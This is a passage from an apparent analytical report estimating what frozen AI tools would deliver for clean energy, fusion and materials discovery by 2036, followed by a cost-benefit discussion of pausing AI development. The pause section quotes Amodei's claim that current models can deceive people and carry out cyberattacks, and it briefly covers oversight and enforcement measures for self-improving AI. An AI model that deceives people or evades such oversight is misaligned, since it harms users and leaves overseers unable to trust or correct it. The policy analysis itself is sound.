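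A second group used AI to prevent tearing instabilities, in which magnetic field lines in the plasma break and reconnect, letting heat escape and sometimes ending the experiment. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a model on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. It could predict these instabilities up to 300 milliseconds ahead, which gave a controller time to change the heating and the plasma's shape. In live experiments the controller kept the predicted risk below a chosen limit, even in conditions that made tearing more likely.

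#### Fast simulators

Detailed simulations of plasma turbulence can take days on a supercomputer, but researchers can train a neural network on the results to approximate them quickly. TORAX, an open-source simulator from Google DeepMind, combines such networks with equations for how heat and particles move through the plasma. It can calculate how a small change in each setting would affect the result, so a computer can improve a whole experiment plan without trying settings at random. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a tokamak called SPARC, works with Google DeepMind on these methods and uses AI to refine parts before making prototypes.

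These tools are least reliable under power-plant conditions, where they are needed most. In a power plant, fusion reactions would supply most of the plasma's heat. No tokamak has yet operated that way, so a network trained on today's machines may make poor predictions for a much hotter plasma. The IEA notes that data are scarce in general because large machines run relatively few experiments, each under its own conditions.

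#### Magnets, materials and construction

A working fusion plant also poses engineering problems that better control can't solve. Its superconducting magnets have to survive enormous forces. Its walls have to withstand years of bombardment by fast neutrons, which make metals brittle, and researchers have no facility that can fully reproduce this damage. The plant would also have to make its own tritium, a rare form of hydrogen used as fuel. A large plant would burn about 55 kilograms a year, more than the world's civilian stock.

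In 2024, the managers of ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, postponed full operation with fusion fuel by four years, to 2039. The causes included badly shaped sections of the vacuum vessel and corroded cooling pipes, which even a perfect plasma controller would not have prevented.

Suppose a hypothetical company needs four years to design a fusion plant, seven to make the parts and build it, and four to bring it to full power. If AI halves the design time and takes a year off the last stage, the plant is ready after twelve years instead of fifteen. That saving is useful, but a project that started at the beginning of a freeze would still finish after 2036. The IEA doubts that the recent wave of AI will speed up fusion deployment at all.

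### Electricity for data centres

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects this to reach about 950 by 2030, or 3% of world demand. The potential savings of 13 exajoules equal about 3,600 terawatt-hours, so just over a quarter of them would match the consumption of every data centre in 2030, including those not used for AI. The comparison is rough because much of the saving is fuel or heat, which is less valuable than electricity. The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes of CO₂ in 2035, a quarter of the 1.4 billion tonnes that AI could save elsewhere.

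Comparing the two figures can mislead, because the savings come mostly from small models that control furnaces, vehicles and heating systems. These models need only a small fraction of the computing power that chatbots and video generators use. A country could have most of the savings without most of the data centres, or the reverse.

In a freeze, data centres would probably use the chips that now train models to serve customers instead. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but it would fall more slowly without new, smaller models. More people would use agents, which can need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer.

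A freeze in AI progress would probably affect electricity use most through investment. Data centres now cost more than technology companies can fund themselves, so construction depends on what investors expect to earn. Many would expect less if no stronger models were coming. The IEA projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030. That is consistent with the projected 2030 total of 950 terawatt-hours for all data centres if AI-focused centres used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025 and use by other centres grows by 40%. After another year of 50% growth, AI-focused centres would be using about 255 terawatt-hours a year when the freeze began. If their use stayed at that level, all data centres would use about 700 terawatt-hours in 2030. Companies would finish many of the centres already under construction, so a total of 750 to 900 is more likely.

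Lower demand would ease pressure on grids, but new kinds of power plant would lose customers. Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* reports that technology companies signed about 40% of corporate contracts for renewable power. During 2025, the companies' planned purchases from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts, although the first of these reactors won't start until around 2030. If a freeze led companies to cancel some of these deals, fewer reactors would get built, and their makers would learn less about building them cheaply.

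### Energy by the end of 2036

The estimates below compare ten years with frozen AI tools to ten years without AI. For laboratory research, they use the same range as for aging biology, 11 to 12.5 years of progress in ten years. Research accounts for only about half of the fall in solar and battery costs, so in ten years those costs would fall as far as they would in 10.5 to 11.3 years without AI.

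| Measure | Estimate for 2036 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Price of solar panels | 2% to 12% lower | The low figure assumes steady additions, the high one a doubling every three years |
| Price of battery packs | 4% to 9% lower | Total production doubles every three years |
| Energy saved by running things better | 1% to 3% of world use | Companies achieve between a third and all of the IEA's potential, before rebound effects |
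| CO₂ emissions from energy | 1% to 4% lower | The same |
| Electricity from fusion | None, or a negligible amount | Construction and materials testing take most of the decade |

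## Materials

Better batteries, solar cells and magnets usually depend on better materials. Most AI research on materials concerns inorganic crystals, solids whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern, such as those in battery cathodes. Plastics, glasses and composites are at least as important commercially, but the best-known predictions leave them out.

### From prediction to product

A new crystal passes through four stages before anyone can buy it. The times below are rough estimates, not measured averages.

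| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A computer estimates whether the compound would be stable and useful | Seconds to days |
| First synthesis | Chemists try recipes until the compound forms, then check its structure | Days to months |
| Testing and refinement | They measure its properties, adjust its composition and build small devices | 1 to 5 years |
| Scale-up | Companies learn to make it cheaply and prove that it is reliable | 5 to 10 years or more |

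Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, note that a single new stable crystal can take months of experiments. The last stage is usually the longest, as it was for battery cathodes. AI has so far most changed the first stage, which was already the shortest.

### How researchers predict stability

A compound is stable if it does not tend to break down into other compounds. To predict this, researchers calculate its energy with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the quantum mechanics of electrons in a solid. They then compare that energy with the energies of other compounds that contain the same elements.

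Suppose elements A and B already form two compounds, A₃B with an energy of −80 units per atom and AB₃ with an energy of −120. An equal mixture of the two contains equal numbers of A and B atoms and has an energy of −100, so a new compound, AB, is stable only if its energy is below that. At −90, it would tend to separate into the other two. The convex hull is a plot of the lowest energy available at every proportion of A to B, and compounds on the hull count as stable.

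A compound predicted to be stable can lose that status when someone finds a more stable competitor. A bigger problem is that the calculations assume a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, whereas chemists make most inorganic crystals in hot furnaces. Heat favours disorder, in which similar elements share the same positions at random. If half of a compound's atoms are in positions that two elements could share equally, random mixing at 1,000 °C lowers its free energy by about 38 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. The ordered crystal forms only if ordering lowers the energy by more than that, and many predicted crystals are stable by a smaller margin. The disordered version is often a compound chemists already know.

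A stable compound may also be useless. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* that chemists normally call a compound a material only once it has shown some use. Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age*, treat predictions as candidates for the laboratory and reserve the word "discovery" for compounds that someone has made.

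### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

Google DeepMind's GNoME is a specialised model that estimates a crystal's energy far faster than DFT can. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) first trained it on about 69,000 materials. They generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals, and used GNoME to select those likely to be stable. They then checked the selected candidates with DFT and trained the next version on the results. When GNoME was given the candidates' structures, the share of its selections that DFT confirmed rose from under 6% to over 80% over six rounds.

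The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with those in earlier databases. Only 381,000 of them remained stable (on the new convex hull) when they were also compared with each other. Researchers had previously known of about 48,000 stable crystals by the same computational standard.

Other scientists had already made 736 of the structures GNoME predicted, which is good evidence that the method can find real compounds. But they hadn't used GNoME to find them, and the matches don't show how many of the other predictions would fail.

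Cheetham and Seshadri found "scant evidence" of new, credible and useful compounds in GNoME's database. They picked ten entries at random and found a closely related known compound for each. Many entries assign nearly identical metals to separate positions, although the metals would almost certainly mix in a real crystal. About 42,000 entries, or 11% of the database, contain radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which have few uses in ordinary products.

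In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) later estimated how common disorder is across the whole GNoME database. They trained a model on experimental crystals to predict from a formula whether elements would share positions. The model was right for 90% of the crystals held back for testing. It classed 80% to 84% of GNoME's compounds as probably disordered, compared with 39% to 47% of those in the Materials Project, an older database. The figure for GNoME is less certain because its compounds are unlike those in the training data.

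If the estimate is right, about 61,000 to 76,000 of the 381,000 crystals could form with their atoms ordered as predicted. Laboratories would need a long time to test even that many. *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*, a December 2025 news report, says critics have called for the GNoME paper's retraction because many of its "new" crystals were duplicates. *The AlphaFold moment for materials is not any time soon*, a LessWrong forum post, says its author knows of no new material that has come from GNoME.

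### The A-Lab's disputed compounds

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was built to test such predictions quickly. Its robots mix powders, heat them and record how the product scatters X-rays, which depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software then judges whether the target compound has formed and, if not, chooses another recipe. In 2023 the team reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

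*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. About two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the targets. For others, a mixture of known compounds fit the data better. Leeman, Liu and colleagues were impressed by the robots but found the automated analysis unreliable.

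The A-Lab team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later explained in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction software and "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 successes, with four inconclusive. The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions, since the team counts partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

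The laboratory was therefore much better at making compounds than at discovering new ones. A laboratory that makes dozens of compounds in 17 days is useful even if all of them are already known, but it needs better targets and more careful analysis before it can add to the list of known materials.

### Designing a compound for a purpose

GNoME searched for any stable crystal, whereas Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals with properties the user requests. Tian Xie, who led the MatterGen project, told Nature that this is much more efficient than creating millions of candidates by brute force.

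For a laboratory test, the team asked MatterGen for a crystal that strongly resists compression, with a target of 200 gigapascals. It proposed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, TaCr₂O₆, which collaborators made and measured at 169 gigapascals. That was fairly close to the target, but the compound was disordered, and chemists had first made it in 1971. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) cites it as an example of generative models still handling disorder poorly. A known compound with the right properties could still be valuable to a manufacturer, but the test is weak evidence that MatterGen can find new compounds.

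In early 2024, Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) reported a search for a new solid electrolyte, the part of a battery that carries ions between the electrodes. AI models narrowed 32 million candidates to about 500,000 that looked stable, and further filters and simulations cut the list to 18. The whole screening took about 80 hours of computing. PNNL's chemists made one of the finalists, which replaced up to 70% of the lithium in a known type of electrolyte with sodium, and used it in a working prototype battery.

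Screening took up very little of the project, which lasted less than nine months. Most of the work of turning a prototype into a product also remains. Manufacturers would need to know how long the battery lasts, how fast it charges and whether they could make the electrolyte cheaply.

### How often predicted compounds form

In the most informative recent test, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 compounds that three large databases listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and heated some samples for another week at 1,000 °C. Ordinary DFT produced many of the databases' entries, but the test applies to GNoME too, because GNoME uses the same standard of stability.

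Eight of the 34 compounds formed, two of them in a different arrangement than predicted. Three of the eight were entirely new, and a 1974 paper had reported a fourth without giving its structure. Most of the failures were disordered or separated into several compounds. Of the 31 compounds listed in more than one database, 14 were stable according to one and unstable according to another.

The table compares this result with other tests that Di Gianluca and colleagues describe.

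| Test | Compounds attempted | Formed, by the team's own count | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier's team, one well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan's team, sulphides and selenides | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Prein's team, database targets | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| A-Lab, after the correction | 57 | 36 | None, according to Leeman |
| Di Gianluca's team, database targets | 34 | 8 | 3 |

Gautier's team had the best record, published in 2015, before any of the AI systems described here. The team chose a well-understood family of compounds and kept to predictions with a large margin of stability, so choosing the right candidates mattered more than having many of them.

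Existing tools can help with that choice. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that 11 of their targets passed three tests: Jakob's model gave them a low chance of disorder, one of the databases placed them below the hull, and small movements of the atoms didn't make the structure collapse in a simulation. Eight of the 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team worked out these criteria from the same 34 compounds, so the criteria will probably work less well on the next batch. Three of the eight compounds that formed were already known, and excluding them leaves five successes out of eight.

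### What has reached the market

No well-documented product on sale seems to rely on a crystal first predicted by one of these systems. That isn't surprising after three years, given how long scale-up takes. The start-up CuspAI may be among the companies closer to a product. *CuspAI*, by its investor Kleiner Perkins, reports that the company worked with the Finnish chemicals firm Kemira to look for materials that remove the long-lasting pollutants called PFAS from water. It says 20 designs are now going into development, though these may still fail.

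Automated laboratories have produced more results when optimising something that already works. In 2026, an OpenAI agent directed robots at the company Ginkgo Bioworks through more than 36,000 reactions that make proteins without living cells. The cost of making a protein fell 40% below a published benchmark, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Tuning a battery electrolyte is similar to this biochemistry problem, since both have a known starting point and a number to improve. Latitude Media's *Inside a $300 million bet on AI for materials discovery* also suggests that AI may be better at optimising known materials than at finding entirely new ones.

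### The Toner-Rodgers study

None of these cases shows how much AI helps a working research department. For six months, economists thought a paper had measured this. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted the paper in November 2024. He claimed that at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers, teams with an AI tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations, as The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot* reports. The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress both cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

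On 16 May 2025, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Privacy law prevented MIT from publishing what its review had found. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists who were thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings.

The 44% figure should therefore not be used, even as a rough guide or an upper limit. That isn't evidence that AI fails to help, but it leaves materials science with no field measurement of AI's effect on discovery. Any estimate has to come from task models, hit rates and laboratory speed instead.

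### When synthesis is the limit

The earlier example of a laboratory that can test only twenty compounds a year used invented success rates. A more realistic example uses the Florida test, in which 3 in 34 compounds turned out to be new. If a laboratory can make and check 120 compounds a year, about 11 of them would be new at that rate. It would need more than 3,000 years to work through GNoME's 381,000 candidates.

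If the laboratory tests only compounds that pass the three Florida criteria, and 3 in 11 are new, it finds 33 new compounds a year. Suppose also that one new compound in a hundred is worth developing, and that the company's engineers can take on one of these every two years. Both figures are invented, but every company has some limit of this kind.

| Laboratory | Compounds tested per year | New compounds | Leads found | Leads developed |
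|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current predictions | 120 | 11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Ten times as many predictions | 120 | 11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Better selection | 120 | 33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Synthesis ten times as fast | 1,200 | 106 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Better selection and faster synthesis | 1,200 | 327 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

A laboratory that works ten times faster finds ten times as many leads, but the company develops only about five times as many because its engineers can't handle more. Adding better selection doesn't raise that number, but it lets the company choose the best of six or seven leads each time, which could matter a lot if leads differ widely in quality.

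Faster synthesis shortens a project much less than it shortens the synthesis step itself. If first synthesis takes one year of a twelve-year path to market, doing it ten times as fast saves about eleven months, or 7.5% of the total.

### Better AI or more capital?

The A-Lab, which already exists, is ten times as fast as the laboratory in this example. At 58 targets in 17 days, it would get through about 1,200 a year. According to Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*, it cost $2 million and has three robotic arms, eight furnaces and room for up to 200 samples a day. It gets through far fewer targets than samples because one target can take several recipes. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) puts the A-Lab's capacity at 50 to 100 times that of a person.

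Building more of these laboratories mainly takes money. The start-up Periodic Labs raised $300 million in its first large funding round, enough to equip 150 A-Labs at the 2023 price, not counting staff and buildings. More elaborate systems cost far more, such as the $47 million one from Ginkgo that PNNL opened in December 2025.

Some delays have nothing to do with intelligence. When racks jam or samples spill at night, according to Scientific American, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. Heating also takes time. At 200 samples a day, each of the A-Lab's furnaces handles 25 a day. If every sample needed a week of heating, as some did in Florida, each furnace would have to hold 175 at once, so the lab would need more furnaces.

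The strongest argument for needing better AI is the analysis that went wrong in 2023. If software can't tell a new compound from a known one, faster robots just produce more false discoveries. But researchers have made progress with tools that would still be available if AI stopped improving. The Florida team used several versions of Claude to write analysis code and fit X-ray patterns, while people made the final decisions. The A-Lab now also measures which elements its samples contain (Recatala Gomez, 2026), so it no longer has to rely on X-ray diffraction alone.

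Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, objects more broadly in Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence and that testing more samples only produces slightly better versions of what exists. That may be true of a room-temperature superconductor. But batteries and solar cells became cheap through a long series of small improvements, so testing more samples could deliver much of the practical benefit.

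Automation also suits only some of the work. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the Stanford data scientist James Zou says that lab automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that the equipment can be prohibitively expensive. About 44% of the scientists in Google's survey said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Spending on robots would therefore address a common bottleneck, but robots that mix powders can't run a five-year durability test.

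The type of freeze matters here more than in most fields. GNoME became accurate because its developers kept retraining it on new results. The LessWrong post argues that materials science is now short of experimental data rather than models, and automated laboratories could supply that data. Researchers couldn't train new models on it under a total freeze, so the laboratories would be less useful than under a frontier freeze.

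### Materials by the end of 2036

With frozen AI tools, laboratory science in general would make an estimated 11 to 12.5 years of progress in ten years. Automated laboratories could add to this in materials science. If they gradually took over a quarter of the physical work (a tenth of all research hours) at a tenth of the cost, a multiplier of 1.4 would rise to about 1.66 by the end of the decade, according to Jones's formula with θ at −1. Because the change is gradual and research gets harder, this would add about one year of progress over the decade. Some of that gain would come from robotics rather than AI.

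Materials science would therefore make an estimated 11 to 13.5 years' worth of laboratory progress in ten years. The low end assumes that automated laboratories stay rare, and the high end assumes that investors keep paying for them after AI models stop improving. A total freeze would probably keep progress below 13 years' worth.

Products would gain less by 2036. If an improvement to a known material takes five years to get from the laboratory to the factory, materials on sale that year would be about six to eighteen months ahead of where they would be without AI. A crystal first predicted in 2027 would typically reach large-scale production around 2040, so probably no more than a handful of specialised products would use entirely new crystals by 2036.

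## How the estimates bear on slowing AI down

Opponents of a pause argue that if advanced AI would soon cure most diseases, it could save many of the people who would die during a pause. Today's AI weakens this argument only to the extent that it would save some of the same people without improving further.

### The argument from delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early version of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). A technologically mature civilisation could support a vast number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay in reaching that stage loses an enormous number of possible lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny share of those lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. By this reasoning, lowering the risk of extinction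 by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a very different answer by considering only people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, so doing without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) is not safe either. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone, launching still gives people longer lives on average than never launching whenever

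(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would drop to 33%. Both figures apply to giving up superintelligence for ever. A pause only postpones it, so pausing is worthwhile even if it removes a much smaller risk.

The best-known optimistic forecast is a 2024 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) quote it in their chapter *AI in Science*.

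In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how much risk faster growth would justify. In his model, AI speeds up growth but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone, and society decides how long to use it before stopping for good. If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year at a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a person's yearly consumption, because the 1% risk of death then cancels out the gain from 10% more consumption.

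In Jones's model, how long society should use AI depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, assuming a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today. If every doubling of consumption adds equally to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster (a curvature of 2 instead of 1 in the standard formula), society should stop within five years, at a total risk of about 4%. The value of extra years of life falls much more slowly. Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk in the model rises greatly once AI also reduces death rates.

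The argument against delay is therefore strongest when it is about survival rather than wealth. At the current rate, about 620 million people will die in the next ten years. If Amodei is right, many of them would live to see a cure if AI were not delayed. The old and the sick have the least time to wait for safer AI. Bostrom adds that anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off should generally want superintelligence sooner.

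### Subtracting what frozen tools deliver

A pause would forgo only the benefits of further improvement, since people would keep the tools they already have. An estimate of that loss should therefore leave out what existing tools can deliver. How much this changes the estimate depends on how fast AI would otherwise have improved.

Subtracting what frozen tools would still deliver matters a great deal if AI's contribution to research would have grown gradually. In the earlier growth example, continued AI progress puts technology 3.3 years ahead after five years, and frozen tools deliver half of that lead. Counting the whole 3.3 years as the loss from a five-year pause therefore doubles the true figure. For a one-year pause, the same mistake makes the loss look about five times too large.

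The correction matters much less if advanced AI would transform medicine at once. Assume that, without a pause, AI would end all deaths immediately. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. The share of people who would die during a five-year pause is

1 − (1 − 0.0075)⁵ = 3.7%

So the pause breaks even when it lowers the chance that everyone dies by about 3.7 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 6.3%. A slightly smaller reduction would be enough, because some of the people who die during the pause would have died in the catastrophe anyway. But someone who thinks the total risk from AI is below 3.7% could not justify the pause on these assumptions, even if it removed all of the risk.

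If frozen tools prevent a share f of the deaths, the break-even figure becomes 3.7 × (1 − f). In the estimates for aging biology, frozen tools add at most two months to life expectancy by the end of 2036, which corresponds to about 1.4% fewer deaths at each age, or f = 0.014. Even if that gain arrived on the first day of the pause, the break-even figure would only fall from 3.7 to 3.6 points. Preventing a tenth of all deaths, far more than the estimates support, would still leave it at 3.3.

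Individuals also differ widely from the average. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.35% chance of dying within five years, while an 80-year-old has roughly a 25% chance. If both cared only about their own survival, a five-year pause that cut AI risk by half a percentage point would benefit the 20-year-old, but even a cut of 20 points would leave the 80-year-old worse off.

### How long to wait

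Bostrom's paper also works out when to stop waiting. Safety research reduces the risk of launching AI, but people die in the meantime, so the best moment comes when another year of research would save no more lives than the wait would cost. In the simplest version of the model, this happens when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety research shrinks the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% because that rate, if constant, gives people 40 more years on average. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, P is about 19%, so a world that starts with a 20% risk should wait only eight months.

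However, real death rates are low for most people and rise steeply in old age. Only 0.75% of people now die each year, less than a third of Bostrom's figure. Using 0.75% in the formula lowers P to 6%, and the world that starts at 20% should then wait about 11 years. That is too long, because death rates among people now alive would rise as they aged. The best wait is probably between the two answers, but the lower death rate is much more accurate for a pause of a few years.

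In Bostrom's more detailed models, which account for impatience, quality of life and safety tests, the best policy is usually a pause of months or a few years. It is also better to pause late, because once developers have a system capable of superintelligence, they can test it directly, and a month of safety work should achieve more then than it would now. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI. Bostrom says the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

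On this view, a freeze in December 2026 might come too early. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that the time is already right. Researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of 2023, he says, but they can learn a lot from today's, which can act independently, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. Amodei still expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but he wants companies to slow down and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By the calculation above, the loss from a one-year delay is equivalent to at most 0.75 points of risk, and the loss from a two-year delay to at most 1.5.

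### Bottlenecks that would also slow advanced AI

The figure of 3.7 points is based on the assumption that AI ends all deaths the moment it arrives. If animal studies, clinical trials and production limit what advanced AI can do for medicine, a pause does much less harm. The table compares three cases. It counts the years of life lost to a pause, because postponing a death by a few years is worth less than preventing it altogether.

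| What advanced AI would do | Average loss from a five-year pause | Break-even fall in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| End all deaths at once | 3.7% of a life with no natural limit | 3.7 points |
| Cure cancer and heart disease at once | 12 weeks | 0.5 points |
| Choose better drug targets, with trials as slow as now | 8 weeks | 0.4 points |

In the second case, the two cures would add 6.3 years to the average life, and 3.7% of people would die before getting them. Averaged over everyone, that is a loss of 0.23 years per person, compared with the about 46 years each person would lose to extinction.

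The third case uses the drug estimates from aging biology. For the same money, frozen tools would raise the number of approvals by up to 28%, and AI that also chose better targets would raise it by 58%. If new drugs normally add a year to life expectancy per decade, five years at the lower rate would leave life expectancy about 0.15 years shorter than five years at the higher rate.

Bottlenecks reduce the number of extra deaths a pause would cause because they limit how much AI can improve medicine. A fixed waiting time has little effect on that number by itself. If every cure needed ten years of trials and nothing else held it back, a five-year pause would still make every cure five years late, and the extra deaths would come in the late 2030s. The pause would cause fewer deaths if researchers used it to finish slow work. For example, they could check aging clocks against long trials, so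 that later AI could test its drugs faster.

#### Could advanced AI remove the bottlenecks?

Amodei's forecast requires AI to get past today's bottlenecks, and there are some good reasons to think it could. Trials are large and slow partly because most new drugs help only a little. The drug in the earlier example, which cuts deaths by a tenth, needed a five-year trial of roughly 30,000 people. By the same formula, a drug that halves deaths would need only a two-year trial of about 2,200 people. Advanced AI might also predict which drugs will fail, design better laboratory robots and help hospitals find patients for trials.

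Some delays would remain. A short trial can't reveal harm that appears after ten years, and a new drug still has to reach billions of people. Bostrom accepts that AI slightly weaker than superintelligence is unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, because treatments have to go through trials and then spread around the world. Yet his model assumes that deaths fall as soon as superintelligence arrives. The two claims are consistent only if superintelligence can avoid the delays that hold back slightly weaker AI, and the paper gives little reason to expect that.

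Charles Jones's later work also puts more weight on bottlenecks. Agrawal and colleagues describe a 2026 model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI gradually takes over more of the economy's tasks, yet output is only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. Jones also calculates that automating all mental work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by just 50%, because the remaining work would limit the gain.

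These are models of the whole economy, so they can't rule out a sudden advance in medicine. But together with the record of drug development, they make the first row of the table look unlikely for the first few years after advanced AI arrives. A break-even figure of 0.4 to 1 point for a five-year pause seems more realistic, though a figure closer to 3.7 would suit anyone confident that AI could bypass trials. The choice between these figures matters far more than the exact value of f.

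### People who don't exist yet

All of these figures count only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might live later, whereas a five-year pause would cost later generations very little. If those lost future lives matter W times as much as the lives of everyone alive today, the break-even figure for the most extreme case becomes

3.7 ÷ (1 + W) points

If the future matters as much as the present, W is 1 and the pause needs to remove 1.8 points of risk. If it matters ten times as much, 0.3 points is enough. If it matters a thousand times as much, less than 0.004 points is enough, and the lives lost during the pause hardly affect the decision. This is why *Astronomical Waste* favours safety over speed.

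Bostrom has not changed his position between the two papers. In the introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse future generations too but left them out because of length. In a reply in the paper's comments, apparently by Bostrom, the writer says they would not endorse the present-people view all things considered.

Giving weight to the future does not always favour a pause, because other dangers could also cause extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off risk from launching AI with the yearly risk of remaining without it. The best time to launch is when safety research stops reducing the launch risk faster than the yearly risk builds up. Binder was surprised to find that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Suppose advanced AI would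 remove other extinction risks that add up to 0.1% a year. A five-year pause would then have to lower the AI risk by an extra half a percentage point to be worthwhile, whatever W is.

A large W also makes a badly designed pause much worse. If a pause pushed AI development towards less careful companies and raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the harm would grow in proportion to the weight on the future.

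### A pause limited to self-improving AI

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that a pause could even speed up science for a while. Millidge thinks the serious danger comes from the few uses in which AI improves AI, such as automated AI research and chip design, and would ban only those.

Companies train models in particular skills by building collections of data and practice problems, so a team working on AI research problems isn't available to work on biology ones. A ban on self-improvement could move that effort, and the money behind it, into science. Millidge guesses that a company that spent a whole frontier model's budget on biology could make the model 10 to 100 times as capable in that field. Without a ban, companies may buy so much computing power for self-improvement that scientists can't afford any.

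#### Investment

Science would get more money only if its share of AI spending grew by a larger factor than total spending shrank. If the ban cut spending in half and science's share rose from 5% to 15%, science would get 50% more money. If spending fell by 80%, the same rise in share would leave science with 40% less.

Millidge expects spending to hold up, because companies could still sell AI for every other purpose and become something like very rich search companies. That seems plausible for their existing business. But investors funding data centres today may be hoping for AI that can do nearly any job, and a ban would weaken that hope.

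Extra money would also do less for laboratory science than for software, where practice problems are much quicker to check. Even if AI did all the desk work in biology, the multiplier would rise to only 3 or 4, or about 2 after allowing for equipment. A narrow ban would therefore help laboratory science most if some of the money went to experiments and automated laboratories.

#### Enforcement

Inspectors can check a limit on total computing power by counting chips and measuring electricity. A narrow ban would require them to know what goes into each training run, as Millidge admits. Companies could claim, sometimes correctly, that practice in programming AI models also helps a biology model.

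Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) suggests three measures that could help: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power between uses. Amodei has also promised independent evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to what employees have. Evaluators with such access could catch a company openly breaking a narrow ban, but the access would be less useful for deciding whether a particular set of programming exercises counts as biology.

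#### General and specialised models

Millidge's proposal works best if skills transfer poorly from one field to another. In that case, a ban on AI research skills takes little away from biology, and a biology model is unlikely to become good at AI research. If skills transfer well, science loses some of the gains it would have had from better general models, and science models pick up some of the skills that the ban is meant to prevent.

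Researchers built AlphaFold and GNoME for single tasks, without starting from a chatbot. But GPT-4b micro, which redesigned the Yamanaka factors, started as a small version of a general model, and Levent Alpöge used another general model, Claude, for the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Scientists also use general models to write code, which is a large part of AI research. The ban would probably be safest and most useful for models of proteins, crystals and weather, and hardest to apply to assistants that write code.

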